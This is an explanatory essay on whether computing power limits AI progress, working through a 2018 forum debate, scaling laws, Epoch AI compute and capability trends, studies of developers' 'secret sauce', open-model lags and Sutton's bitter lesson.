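# Is progress on unsolved AI problems limited by compute? What efficient training and hyperparameter search change

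## The claim that compute limits AI progress, and the terms it needs

Most artificial intelligence (AI) research is now machine learning, in which people write a program that adjusts itself to data instead of writing out the rules of a task by hand. This takes a lot of arithmetic, and computers that do it fast enough are expensive. Some researchers think the supply of computing power limits how fast AI improves. Others think ideas and good engineering are scarcer. The answer matters to forecasters because computing power has grown fairly smoothly, so they can extrapolate it, but nobody has a similar curve for ideas.

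People disagree about which input limits AI progress, though few deny that several matter. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, attributes recent progress to more computing power, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets.

### Training, compute and scaling

A model is a mathematical formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, the computer runs some examples through the formula, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with the next examples until the budget runs out. In supervised learning, the examples come with the right answers, such as labels on photographs. In reinforcement learning, the system acts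 in an environment, often a game, and training makes the choices that led to reward more likely.

Compute is the arithmetic that computers do to train, test or run an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A machine doing a billion operations a second would take about 16 billion years to do that many.

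A benchmark is a fixed test that scores systems so that people can compare them. In ImageNet, for example, systems sort photographs into categories. A benchmark is called solved once systems score near the maximum, which leaves only cost and speed to improve.

Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training starts, rather than values the system learns from data. The usual example is the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the weights. Theory rarely gives the best values, so researchers try several. The crudest method is a grid search, which takes a few candidate values for each setting and trains the system once with every combination. Five settings with five values each require 3,125 training runs.

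A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its compute, its size and the amount of training data. In the simplest form, with compute alone,

error = E + a × C^(−b),

where C is compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b come from fitting the formula to past runs. Take b = 0.05, purely for illustration. Ten times the compute then multiplies the removable part of the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. That is a cut of 11%, and the next cut of 11% costs ten times as much again. The blog Just a Tourist relays a looser version from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who in February 2025 equated a model's intelligence, roughly, with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. That is a slogan, since "intelligence" has no agreed unit, but it has the same shape.

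Better methods achieve more with the same compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a training method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A new method that matches the old result with a quarter of the FLOP has a compute-equivalent gain of four, so adopting it raises a laboratory's effective compute as much as quadrupling its machines would. This multiplication is reliable only if the gain is the same at every scale, which often may not be the case. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* finds that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, gained most from innovations that work best in large runs.

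### The exchange of December 2018

In 2018, OpenAI published estimates of the compute used to produce well-known AI results. Carey (2018) reported in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the largest experiment (AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go) used 300,000 times as much compute as the largest six years earlier (AlexNet, which classifies images). The compute used by the largest experiment had doubled every 3.5 months, and AI forecasters were tempted to extrapolate this trend.

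On 19 December 2018, Kythe, a LessWrong user listed in the forum's archive as Tristan H, published "Reasons compute may not drive AI capabilities growth". Kythe pointed to two kinds of waste. Researchers knew many ways to train faster but mostly did not use them, though in one public contest such techniques, together with more and newer hardware, had cut ImageNet training from ten days to 18 minutes. Researchers also still used grid searches for hyperparameters despite a large literature on better methods, which Kythe had never heard of anyone using in practice.

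Inferring that compute is abundant because researchers waste it is what economists call a revealed-preference argument. If slow training had been a serious problem, researchers would have adopted the tricks for speeding it up, and developers of the standard software libraries would have made them the default. Neither happened, so researchers must have valued their own time more than the compute they used. Kythe did not press this argument very hard, since the sample was one person's reading, researchers might simply be inefficient, and a few well-funded teams might have fixed these problems without telling anyone.

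One commenter objected that the conclusion does not follow even if the observations are right. When people leave a known trick unused, that suggests more compute is cheaper than the engineering. So engineering can replace compute up to a point, and if computers improved more slowly, AI would progress somewhat more slowly too. Compute can drive progress even when it is cheap at the margin. A second commenter described a problem from their own work that needed about 50 gigabytes of memory and ran a hundred times slower with less. Squeezing it into 32 gigabytes might have taken six months, so the commenter bought a machine with 128 gigabytes for a few thousand dollars.

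Rohin Shah, who created the *Alignment Newsletter* and is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, summarised the post in issue 38 and disagreed with its reading of the evidence (Shah, 2018). He thought that academics ignore tricks that speed up training because they expect progress to come from new ideas. In his view, a new idea usually needs only a small test environment, and every trick added to the experiment makes it harder to tell what the idea contributed. Many of the tricks also belong to supervised learning, where they work fairly reliably, and do not carry over to reinforcement learning. On this account, the neglect of these tricks is evidence about what academics believe, since they would neglect them whether or not compute limited the largest projects.

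### The reply as an argument

Shah then restated the bottleneck claim so that results on ImageNet do not affect it. The list below splits his paragraph into numbered premises and adds a fifth that the conclusion needs.

1. The claim concerns advances on big unsolved problems by general methods, meaning methods with little knowledge of the particular problem built in. As a definition this cannot be false, but it could be idle. If specialised systems regularly won on big problems with a fraction of the compute, a limit on general methods would hold nobody up. Comparisons of general and specialised entries on the same problem, with the compute of each on record, would settle that. (Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is the best-known case for the general side.)

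2. ImageNet is not such a problem. Shah calls it basically solved, and puts its compute needs four orders of magnitude below those of AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind built before AlphaGo Zero. The test here is whether problems get cheaper in the same way *before* anyone solves them. ImageNet was itself an open problem in 2012, so its own early record is relevant.

3. On the big unsolved problems, researchers already use efficient training tricks where they can find them, and probably choose hyperparameters in some smarter way than by grid. Shah offers this as an expectation and gives a single example, AlphaGo, which DeepMind tuned by Bayesian optimisation (a search that uses a statistical model of past trials to pick the next one). Evidence would have to come from what frontier teams actually do, and from how much efficiency later teams still found at the same scale.

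4. Cheap advances have explanations that leave the claim standing. People solve a narrow problem by adding domain knowledge or by applying an old technique that nobody had bothered to try on it, or they test a new idea in a simple environment built to suit it. A counterexample would be a general idea that somebody found on small machines and that then moved a big problem without a big run. Experiments that follow an idea from small to large scale bear on this too.

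5. On those problems, more compute would speed progress more than more of any other input. To test this one has to vary compute while the method stays fixed, then vary the method while compute stays fixed, and compare.

The first four premises answer Kythe's counterevidence but give no positive reason to think that compute is the scarce input. The fifth is that compute is the scarce input, but the reply doesn't argue for it. That is reasonable, since the reply was meant to show that the post had aimed at the wrong target. But someone could accept everything Shah wrote about ImageNet and still think that ideas are the bottleneck.

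The restriction to "big" and "general" could also make the claim impossible to test. Whenever a trick that needs little compute solves a problem, a defender can say that the problem was small after all, or that the trick relied on domain knowledge. To test the claim, we have to classify the problems before seeing the results.

The AlphaGo example is ambiguous. By Kythe's rule, people who pass up ways to save compute have compute to spare, so people who tune carefully must be short of it, which supports Shah's view. But careful tuning also substitutes human ingenuity for extra machines, which the commenter on substitution had said was possible.

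The same newsletter carried an argument by Ben Garfinkel that bears on the fifth premise. The steepness of OpenAI's curve had surprised people. If compute had grown much faster than anyone thought, while the results were already known, then each unit of compute had produced less progress than people supposed. Shah partly agreed, saying that someone with a good sense of AI progress who was surprised by the growth of compute should think less of compute's relative benefits. The fast growth of compute therefore does not show that compute drove progress, and to some extent it counts against that view.

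### What "bottleneck" can mean

Shah's claim needs the ordinary sense of "bottleneck", in which compute is the bottleneck if increasing it alone would speed progress more than increasing any other single input. The answer can depend on whether we compare doubling each input or spending the same amount more on each, because doubling a laboratory's compute and doubling its research staff cost very different amounts.

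The strict sense is much stronger, since it means that without more compute the other inputs achieve nothing. If C is compute and L is researchers' work, both measured in suitable units, progress is min(C, L), so when C is smaller, adding to L doesn't help. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers this sense in a hypothetical case where AI systems do the research themselves and improve algorithms with no new hardware. The objection is that progress needs compute-heavy experiments, and perhaps past some point only more compute can accelerate it further. The note calls this one of the strongest objections to such an explosion but judges it unconvincing, with little confidence in its own methods. A training trick that speeds up a run on unchanged machines refutes the strict claim for that problem today, but the claim could still hold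 past some point if such tricks run out.

Compute can be a laboratory's largest expense without being its bottleneck, though people also cite the expense as evidence that it is. Even if a laboratory spends most on compute at current prices, the next dollar might do more good elsewhere. Some of the money may go on grid searches that a better method would make unnecessary. The commenter who needed 50 gigabytes was in the opposite situation, because the hardware cost very little compared with six months of work, but there was no quick way forward without it.

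Another comment in the thread helps explain why intelligent people disagree. It describes two imaginary researchers. Alice thinks that promising methods are hard to invent but usually work once invented. She believes that with a textbook from the future, she could quickly code and train the methods in it, so she thinks the field is short of ideas. Bob thinks that plausible methods are easy to find but that few of them work. For him, progress consists of ruling out the bad ones, and more experiments rule them out faster, so he thinks the field is short of compute. If Bob is right, the two views are partly compatible, since good ideas are scarce *because* compute is. Counting the important ideas that researchers first tried on small machines would then not show how many machines the whole search used.

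### Which compute?

OpenAI's curve shows the compute used in the largest single training runs, but Bob wants experimental compute. This is the part of research compute used for trials other than the final training run that produces a released model's weights.

A laboratory's training runs can grow faster than its total stock of compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that, as the stock grows, each further increase takes longer to arrange. The laboratory could keep its training runs growing fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving them a larger share of the stock. Publicly reported training runs would then keep growing, while researchers would find it harder to get machines for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

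Final runs have also become less uniform. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that when officials drafted the European Union's AI Act, pre-training (the long first phase, on a very large dataset) accounted for 90–99% of total training compute, and the amount of pre-training compute was a reasonable guide to what a model could do. Developers now also spend substantial compute on further training for reasoning, on reward models, and on generating artificial training data, all of which a trend line for pre-training alone leaves out.

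Compute can also be divided by type of hardware. Accelerators, such as graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), do the large matrix multiplications that make up most of training. General-purpose processors (CPUs) run the simulated worlds in which many reinforcement-learning systems practise. Kythe's example was OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2, which used 128,000 CPU cores and only 256 GPUs. Kythe estimated that the CPUs cost five to ten times as much as the GPUs at Google's prices for preemptible machines, which are cheap because Google can reclaim them at short notice. On those figures, the GPUs made up between 9% and 17% of the combined cost, so halving the price of accelerators would have saved OpenAI at most about 8%. By Kythe's figures, the price of renting CPUs fell by only 45% between 2012 and 2017.

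An accelerator's speed is of little use unless its memory can hold the model's weights, the input and the corrections in progress. By Kythe's count, the largest memory on one device stayed close to 24 gigabytes from 2014 to 2017, then rose in 2018 to 48 gigabytes on a GPU and 128 on a TPU. Google's language model BERT at first trained properly only on TPUs with 64 gigabytes. Someone then used three known memory-saving techniques to write a version that fitted on a GPU, so extra engineering work could substitute for hardware.

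More compute may not help a project that is short of a particular kind of compute. Kythe worried that progress would settle to the speed of the slowest component, which would make that one component of compute a bottleneck in the strict sense.

### A worked example, and an objection to it

To compare an efficiency gain with ordinary growth in compute, suppose that each tenfold rise in effective compute adds one step of capability. Under the scaling law above, each step cuts the removable error by the same proportion, though equal cuts may not feel equally useful. If C is physical compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, effective compute is C × A, and the number of steps is log10(C × A).

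If a one-time discovery makes training 100 times more efficient, A rises by a factor of 100. Since log10(100) = 2, the gain is two steps.

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends summarizing recent growth in training compute as 4 to 5 times a year. Growth of 4.5 times a year adds log10(4.5) = 0.65 steps annually, or 1.96 steps in three years, so the hundredfold trick equals about three years of growth. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives for frontier language models, the same gain takes 2.9 years. At the rate OpenAI reported in 2018, a doubling every 3.5 months, it would have taken just under two years.

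One commenter in the 2018 thread used the same arithmetic to play down efficiency. If each tenfold increase in effort moves the field one step, using hardware a hundred times more efficiently moves it only two. That's true, but three years of record-breaking spending also move it only two steps. An efficiency trick gives a one-time gain, whereas compute keeps growing for as long as somebody can fund it. For efficiency to keep up, researchers would have to find another 4.5-fold gain every year.

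The commenter's objection is that the example assumes a fixed growth law and lets people change only how much effective compute they bring to it. A new idea could change the law. Suppose the present method needs 10^n units of compute to reach step n, and a new one needs 10,000 × n³. The new method starts out far worse, needing 10,000 units for the first step, which the old one reaches with 10. The table shows the step each method reaches with a given amount of compute, along with a more modest improvement, a method whose compute requirement multiplies by five per step instead of ten.

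| Compute budget | Cost 10^n | Cost 5^n | Cost 10,000 × n³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 6 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| 10^7 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 10^10 | 10 | 14.3 | 100 |
| 10^12 | 12 | 17.2 | 464 |

The numbers are invented, but any polynomial cost is lower than any exponential one on large enough problems. At a budget of 10^7, the cubic method has a compute-equivalent gain of 1,000, because the old method would need 10^10 to match it. At 10^10, the gain is 10^90. Because the gain depends on the budget, no single efficiency factor can describe such a method, and the calculation "100-fold equals three years" cannot account for it. The commenter noted that even lowering the base of the exponent would be a big deal on complicated tasks, and for this reason leaned towards ideas as the driver of progress.

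The objection shows what an idea of the right kind would do, but not whether such an idea exists for the problems people care about, or how many experiments it would take to find. An early trial could also mislead. At a budget of 10^6, the cubic method looks worse than the method it will replace, so a laboratory that tested it only at that budget would discard it. The commenter also granted that putting more resources into existing techniques had been enough for Dota, and so was unsure whether anyone needs to look for a better law first.

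## Frontier records: computing power and results since 2012

### OpenAI's curve and its critics

The 2018 exchange started from a chart in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a post usually called "AI and Compute". The chart shows how much computation it took to train a selection of well-known systems, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or a little under 10^20 operations.

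OpenAI's researchers estimated training compute in two ways. If a paper described its model fully, they calculated the additions and multiplications for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes through the data. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of GPUs by the days of training and the chip's rated speed, and assumed that the chip ran at about a third of that speed. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. The researchers aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three, which is enough to track a 300,000-fold increase.

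The doubling time of 3.5 months, which OpenAI later gave as 3.4, means roughly tenfold growth a year. OpenAI noted in the original text, quoted by AI Impacts, that doubling every 18 months would have given only a 12-fold rise over the same period. OpenAI later extended the data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012.

OpenAI chose well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time. So the chart shows how fast the largest runs grew, but it can't show that they gave the most important results. OpenAI acknowledged this and listed important work that had needed little compute. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, a few months later, used about 1,860 by Carey's figure, or roughly 20,000 times as much.

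The Transformer is close to a counterexample to Shah's fourth premise, because it is a general idea that somebody found on small machines. But it led to progress on the big problems only after people trained very large Transformers. The 0.089 figure also covers only one training run and excludes any designs the researchers tried and dropped.

Carey estimated how long anyone could afford such growth. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, and the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years because chips got cheaper much more slowly than the runs grew. A technology company that spent a $20 billion research budget on a single experiment could keep up with the growth for about four years. The US government could keep up for five or six years if it spent 1% of GDP, as it did on the Manhattan Project. Cheaper specialised hardware might add three or four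 years.

He was right that the pace could not last. If training compute had kept growing tenfold a year after AlphaGo Zero, a training run in July 2025 would have used about 9 × 10^30 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released that month, used about 1/18,000 of that.

Carey also compared the trend with the human brain. On the median published estimate, simulating a brain for 18 years takes about 7 million petaflop/s-days, and Grok 4's training took 5.8 million. He added that the comparison holds only if the algorithm learns as efficiently as a brain does. A compute trend cannot show whether anybody is close to achieving that.

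In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel described his pessimistic reading of the curve as something like the default. In other fields, such as drug development, people take fast-growing research spending as a bad sign for future progress, and he wanted a clear reason to treat AI differently. He also noted that the chart covers only the richest projects. If progress depends on the computing power a typical talented researcher can use, the chart implies little about progress.

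The forum post *On AI and Compute* (2019) expressed the dispute as an equation, capability = compute × algorithms. Garfinkel had in effect responded to the larger figure for compute by lowering the estimate for algorithms. The post suggested that capability might be higher instead, since nobody could observe it precisely. In the comments, its author agreed that Garfinkel would be right if people had already been tracking a good measure of capability, but they had no such measure in 2019.

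### Epoch AI's figures for compute and capability

The fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI gives for frontier language models follows the top five models since 2020. It amounts to a doubling every 5.2 months, against 3.4 on OpenAI's line. For AI models in general since 2010, Epoch AI gives 4.4-fold and attributes most of it to higher spending. The current figures fit that. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. Multiplied together, these give 5.2, so on a logarithmic scale about three quarters of the growth is money. (The price figure starts in 2023, so the match is rough.)

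Epoch's measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it developed from the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The difficulty in building such an index is that models of different years took different tests, and old tests stop telling good models apart. Educational testing has the same difficulty with pupils who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index borrows the solution used there:

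expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. A computer program fits all three sets of values at once, and then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and counts 264 models. The fit uses benchmark scores alone. Training compute and release dates play no part in it, so a correlation between the index and compute is at least not built in.

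The effect of a gain on the index depends on the benchmark's slope. A gain of 14 points triples the odds of a correct answer on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08 and multiplies them by 19 on one with a slope of 0.21.

The frontier's gain since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, has also been 14 points a year. Reasoning models are language models trained further, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that models without such training gained only 6 points a year, based on records set between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

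This acceleration is hard to explain by growth in training compute alone. Epoch AI describes training compute as growing at a single rate since 2020, about fivefold a year. If compute accounted for all the progress, each tenfold increase would have been worth 9 points in the earlier period and 20 in the later one. The difference coincides with a new method. Epoch AI found the same acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The exception was an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, which allows models only five attempts and no tools, and has just a year of data from before reasoning models.

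The new method also used a lot of compute. Reasoning models do much more arithmetic per answer, which training compute doesn't include. So the break shows both that methods matter and that training compute measures only part of the input.

The index also measures only what benchmarks test. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 trial in which the institute gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of the models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two at the top of the index, met the standard the institute sets for employees.

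### FrontierMath Tier 4

Shah's claim was about big unsolved problems, and FrontierMath Tier 4 was one until recently. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems commissioned by Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part, with research-level problems. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It later solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

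The first score is for the original 50 problems, and the second is for a corrected set of 43, which Epoch released in June 2026 after the audit reported in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The corrections cannot explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right in 2025, a perfect solver would still have scored 58% on the old set, while the best system scored 5%.

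Astra is a general model. It leads the overall index in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* with 166 and has the highest mathematics score, 170, but its software engineering score of 164 is below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI may well have trained it heavily on mathematics, but nobody built a separate system for these problems. Scores on the ARC-AGI puzzle tests also rose steeply in 2026. So general methods did solve problems that looked very hard a year earlier, which is a condition for Shah's first premise to matter in practice.

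It is unclear whether compute made the difference, because no reliable training-compute figure exists for Astra or the other closed models of 2026. In mid-2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, by then a year old. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use in total for research, training and serving customers, but outsiders cannot divide a company's total among its models, so the most striking results on record cannot be plotted against training compute.

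### How much do compute and "secret sauce" explain?

Enough figures exist for slightly older models to allow a statistical comparison. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) wanted to know whether the leading developers have private techniques or simply more compute. They collected training compute figures for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

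They fitted this equation:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder.

The log-odds are the logarithm of score/(1 − score). The period term captures methods that the whole field came to share, the developer term captures a developer's "secret sauce", and the remainder captures what was specific to one model. Dividing any of these by 0.79, the coefficient on the base-10 logarithm of compute, converts it into an equivalent increase in compute, measured in powers of ten. The term for the latest period is 0.69, so moving from the shared methods of 2022–23 to those of 2024–25 had the same effect as using 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute.

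Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They compared the best model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with the best of their last, GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6% and used about 5,000 times as much training compute. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5. Compute contributed +2.9, shared methods +0.7 and the developer +0.3, while the remainder contributed −1.3, which means GPT-4.5 was inefficient for its size.

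Away from the frontier, the result is nearly the opposite. The compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Small developers would need 61 times as much compute to match the most efficient developer. Within the same company, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Across the whole sample, compute, date and developer together leave almost half the variation in scores unexplained.

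This is roughly what one would expect from Shah's reply. The first model to reach a new level needs a lot of compute, and then engineers reduce the compute needed to reach it. But Mertens and colleagues count the help a small model gets from a larger "teacher" as part of the secret sauce, so some of the later saving depends on compute already used to train the teacher.

The frontier result relies partly on outside estimates of training compute, because developers of closed models rarely publish their models' size. Mertens and colleagues call these estimates very uncertain. The one for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is eight times the largest run on Epoch's list. If GPT-4.5 had used only as much compute as Grok 4, then with the same coefficient the contribution of compute would drop from 2.9 to 2.2, still most of the rise. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without any of these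 estimates, scaling remained the main source of frontier gains.

Even with better-corrected numbers, the equation would still have no terms for data quality or the training recipe. A developer keeps its best data and its most thoroughly tested recipe for its most expensive run, so the coefficient on compute will include part of their effect. The study provides no way to measure how much.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

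Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because nobody knew how much compute those models used while answering. Adding ten of them made frontier progress look less dependent on scale, though compute remained the largest factor. The omission matters because GPT-4.5 was the last non-reasoning model to set a record. OpenAI released GPT-5 less than six months later, and it scored 12 points higher on the index, although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model.

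The table compares both with three reasoning models. The index scores are from Epoch AI. The compute estimates for DeepSeek-R1 and o1 are from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which treats the o1 estimate as speculative.

| Model | Release | Index (90% interval) | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | about 4 × 10^25, speculative |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | about 4 × 10^24 |
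| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) | about 4 × 10^27, outside estimate |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 (145.3–148.5) | about 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed by the scale) | unknown, probably below GPT-4.5 |

If these estimates are roughly right, DeepSeek-R1 matched GPT-4.5 with about a thousandth of the compute. But among the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, o1 and Grok 4, scores still rise by three or four points with each tenfold increase in compute. Three shaky estimates from different months prove little, but they suggest how both sides can be right, with training a model to reason raising the score it gets from a given amount of compute, and more compute raising that score further.

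Between February and August 2025, OpenAI gained more from a new way of training than from its largest pre-training run, which seems to show that ideas mattered more than compute. A defender of compute would reply that GPT-5's final run is the wrong thing to count, because the table leaves out the experiments OpenAI needed to learn how to train reasoning models.

### Laboratories with a tenth of the compute

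In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. Yet these two and other developers of open models (models whose weights anyone can download) trail the leading laboratories by months, a smaller gap than one would expect if compute decided who leads.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged the frontier by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. On the index of general capability, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 in June 2026, seven months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that level. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July, a little over four months after GPT-5.4 Pro passed that level. Kimi K3's score is uncertain, so its lag could be anywhere from three to seven months.

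If capability depended on training compute alone, and frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute would be about 17 months behind. But methods also improve, and a follower can use this year's methods. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain from shared methods over about 20 months, or a little over threefold a year. Combined with the growth in compute, this raises effective compute at the frontier about 17-fold a year and shortens the expected lag to about ten months. The real lags are shorter still, so on these assumptions a tenfold gap in compute behaves like a three- to fivefold gap.

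Epoch AI considers whether followers could make up the rest with better ideas of their own. Scarce compute pushes a laboratory towards risky methods that could save a lot of it, while a company with a huge training run has more to lose if such a method fails. But testing ideas also takes compute, and richer laboratories pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Scaling laws, reasoning models and modern Transformer-based language models all came from OpenAI and Google. If anything, Epoch expects the richer laboratories to find new methods faster.

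Followers can also copy leaders. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. But leaders also read what followers publish, so copying narrows the gap only to the extent that followers have more to learn than leaders do.

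Distillation, in the loose sense used here, means training a model on the output of a stronger one. DeepSeek used R1 to produce training material for smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the mathematics competition AIME, against R1's 79.8%, and 62.1% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, against R1's 71.5%. The version with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9% on AIME and 33.8% on GPQA. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of distilling from its model Claude. Such a transfer needs about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text), and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

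The amount of pre-training compute that distillation saves depends on the test. The distilled models needed several orders of magnitude less to match a given score on MATH, but only several times less on GPQA. For broad ability, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several without closing it, and concludes that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier.

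A follower that distills Claude by training on its answers is using Anthropic's compute as well as its own, so its small budget leaves out some of the compute that went into reaching that level. It also can't use distillation to reach a level that no one has reached before. The open models' short lags are good evidence that matching a result takes little compute soon after somebody achieves it, but much weaker evidence about how much compute it takes to be first, which was the subject of Shah's claim.

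### Why the trends leave the cause open

The growth of compute in these records seems to have improved results, but it was also partly caused by them. A laboratory with a good model attracts customers and investors, and it spends their money on more machines. Epoch AI attributes the growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to rising revenue and funding, which let both companies expand faster than the world's total compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

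Compute and capability would rise together even if better methods produced all the progress, as long as investors gave the most machines to whoever had the best model. The best models would still tend to come from the companies with the most compute, and the charts would look much as they do now. Mertens and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing models from the same developer and period, but a company also allocates compute among its own models partly by how promising they look.

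Compute and methods are also hard to separate because some of the growth in compute resulted from better methods, as OpenAI described in 2018. Before 2014 most researchers trained on one to eight GPUs, because few had the software to use more. Between 2014 and 2016 they used 10 to 100, but splitting the data over still more chips helped less and less. Larger runs became worthwhile when people learned to train on huge batches of examples and found other ways to use many chips at once.

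Researchers have also used compute to find new ideas. In neural architecture search, one of the projects on OpenAI's chart, they had a program train 12,800 networks to find a good design. The design was an idea, in the sense that anyone could then use it, but finding it took a lot of compute. Such a case doesn't fit naturally into an accounting that gives one share of progress to compute and another to algorithms.

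Isolating the effect of compute on progress requires a change in compute that is unrelated to the quality of a laboratory's methods. US export controls come fairly close because they limit the chips Chinese laboratories can buy, however good their ideas, but they are still a poor experiment because Chinese companies can also rent or smuggle chips and distil American models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. Chinese models have stayed behind American ones without falling far behind, and Epoch AI tentatively guesses that this is because the overall compute gap has not changed much either.

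A cleaner test of whether compute is the bottleneck may be coming. Spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide per quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, by Epoch AI's count. As the leading laboratories take up a larger share of the world's chips, they will have to slow to the pace of chip production. The case for compute as the bottleneck will be stronger if the index then slows as well, and weaker if it keeps rising by 14 points a year.

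## General methods against specialised ones in Go and on ARC-AGI

Testing Shah's first premise requires problems that people have attacked with both general and specialised methods. Go comes closest to a controlled comparison. The ARC-AGI puzzles are a more recent case, where very small systems can be compared with very large ones.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton argues from the falling price of computation. Researchers usually plan for the computers they have, so the main way left to improve a system is to add human knowledge about the problem. But far more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project. Built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system and make it worse at using the extra computation, while search and learning can use as much as is available. General methods therefore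 end up performing far better than specialised ones, even though they perform worse at first.

Sutton supports this with four examples. In chess, deep search on special hardware beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search succeeded at Go when combined with self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

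He grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but argues that progress then levels off and that researchers who have invested years in their own insights are slow to abandon them. He would build in only methods that let a system discover things for itself.

This supports Shah's first premise but not his fifth. Sutton writes that the human-knowledge approach lost once computation had become available "and a means was found to put it to good use". He doesn't say whether finding that means was harder than getting the computers.

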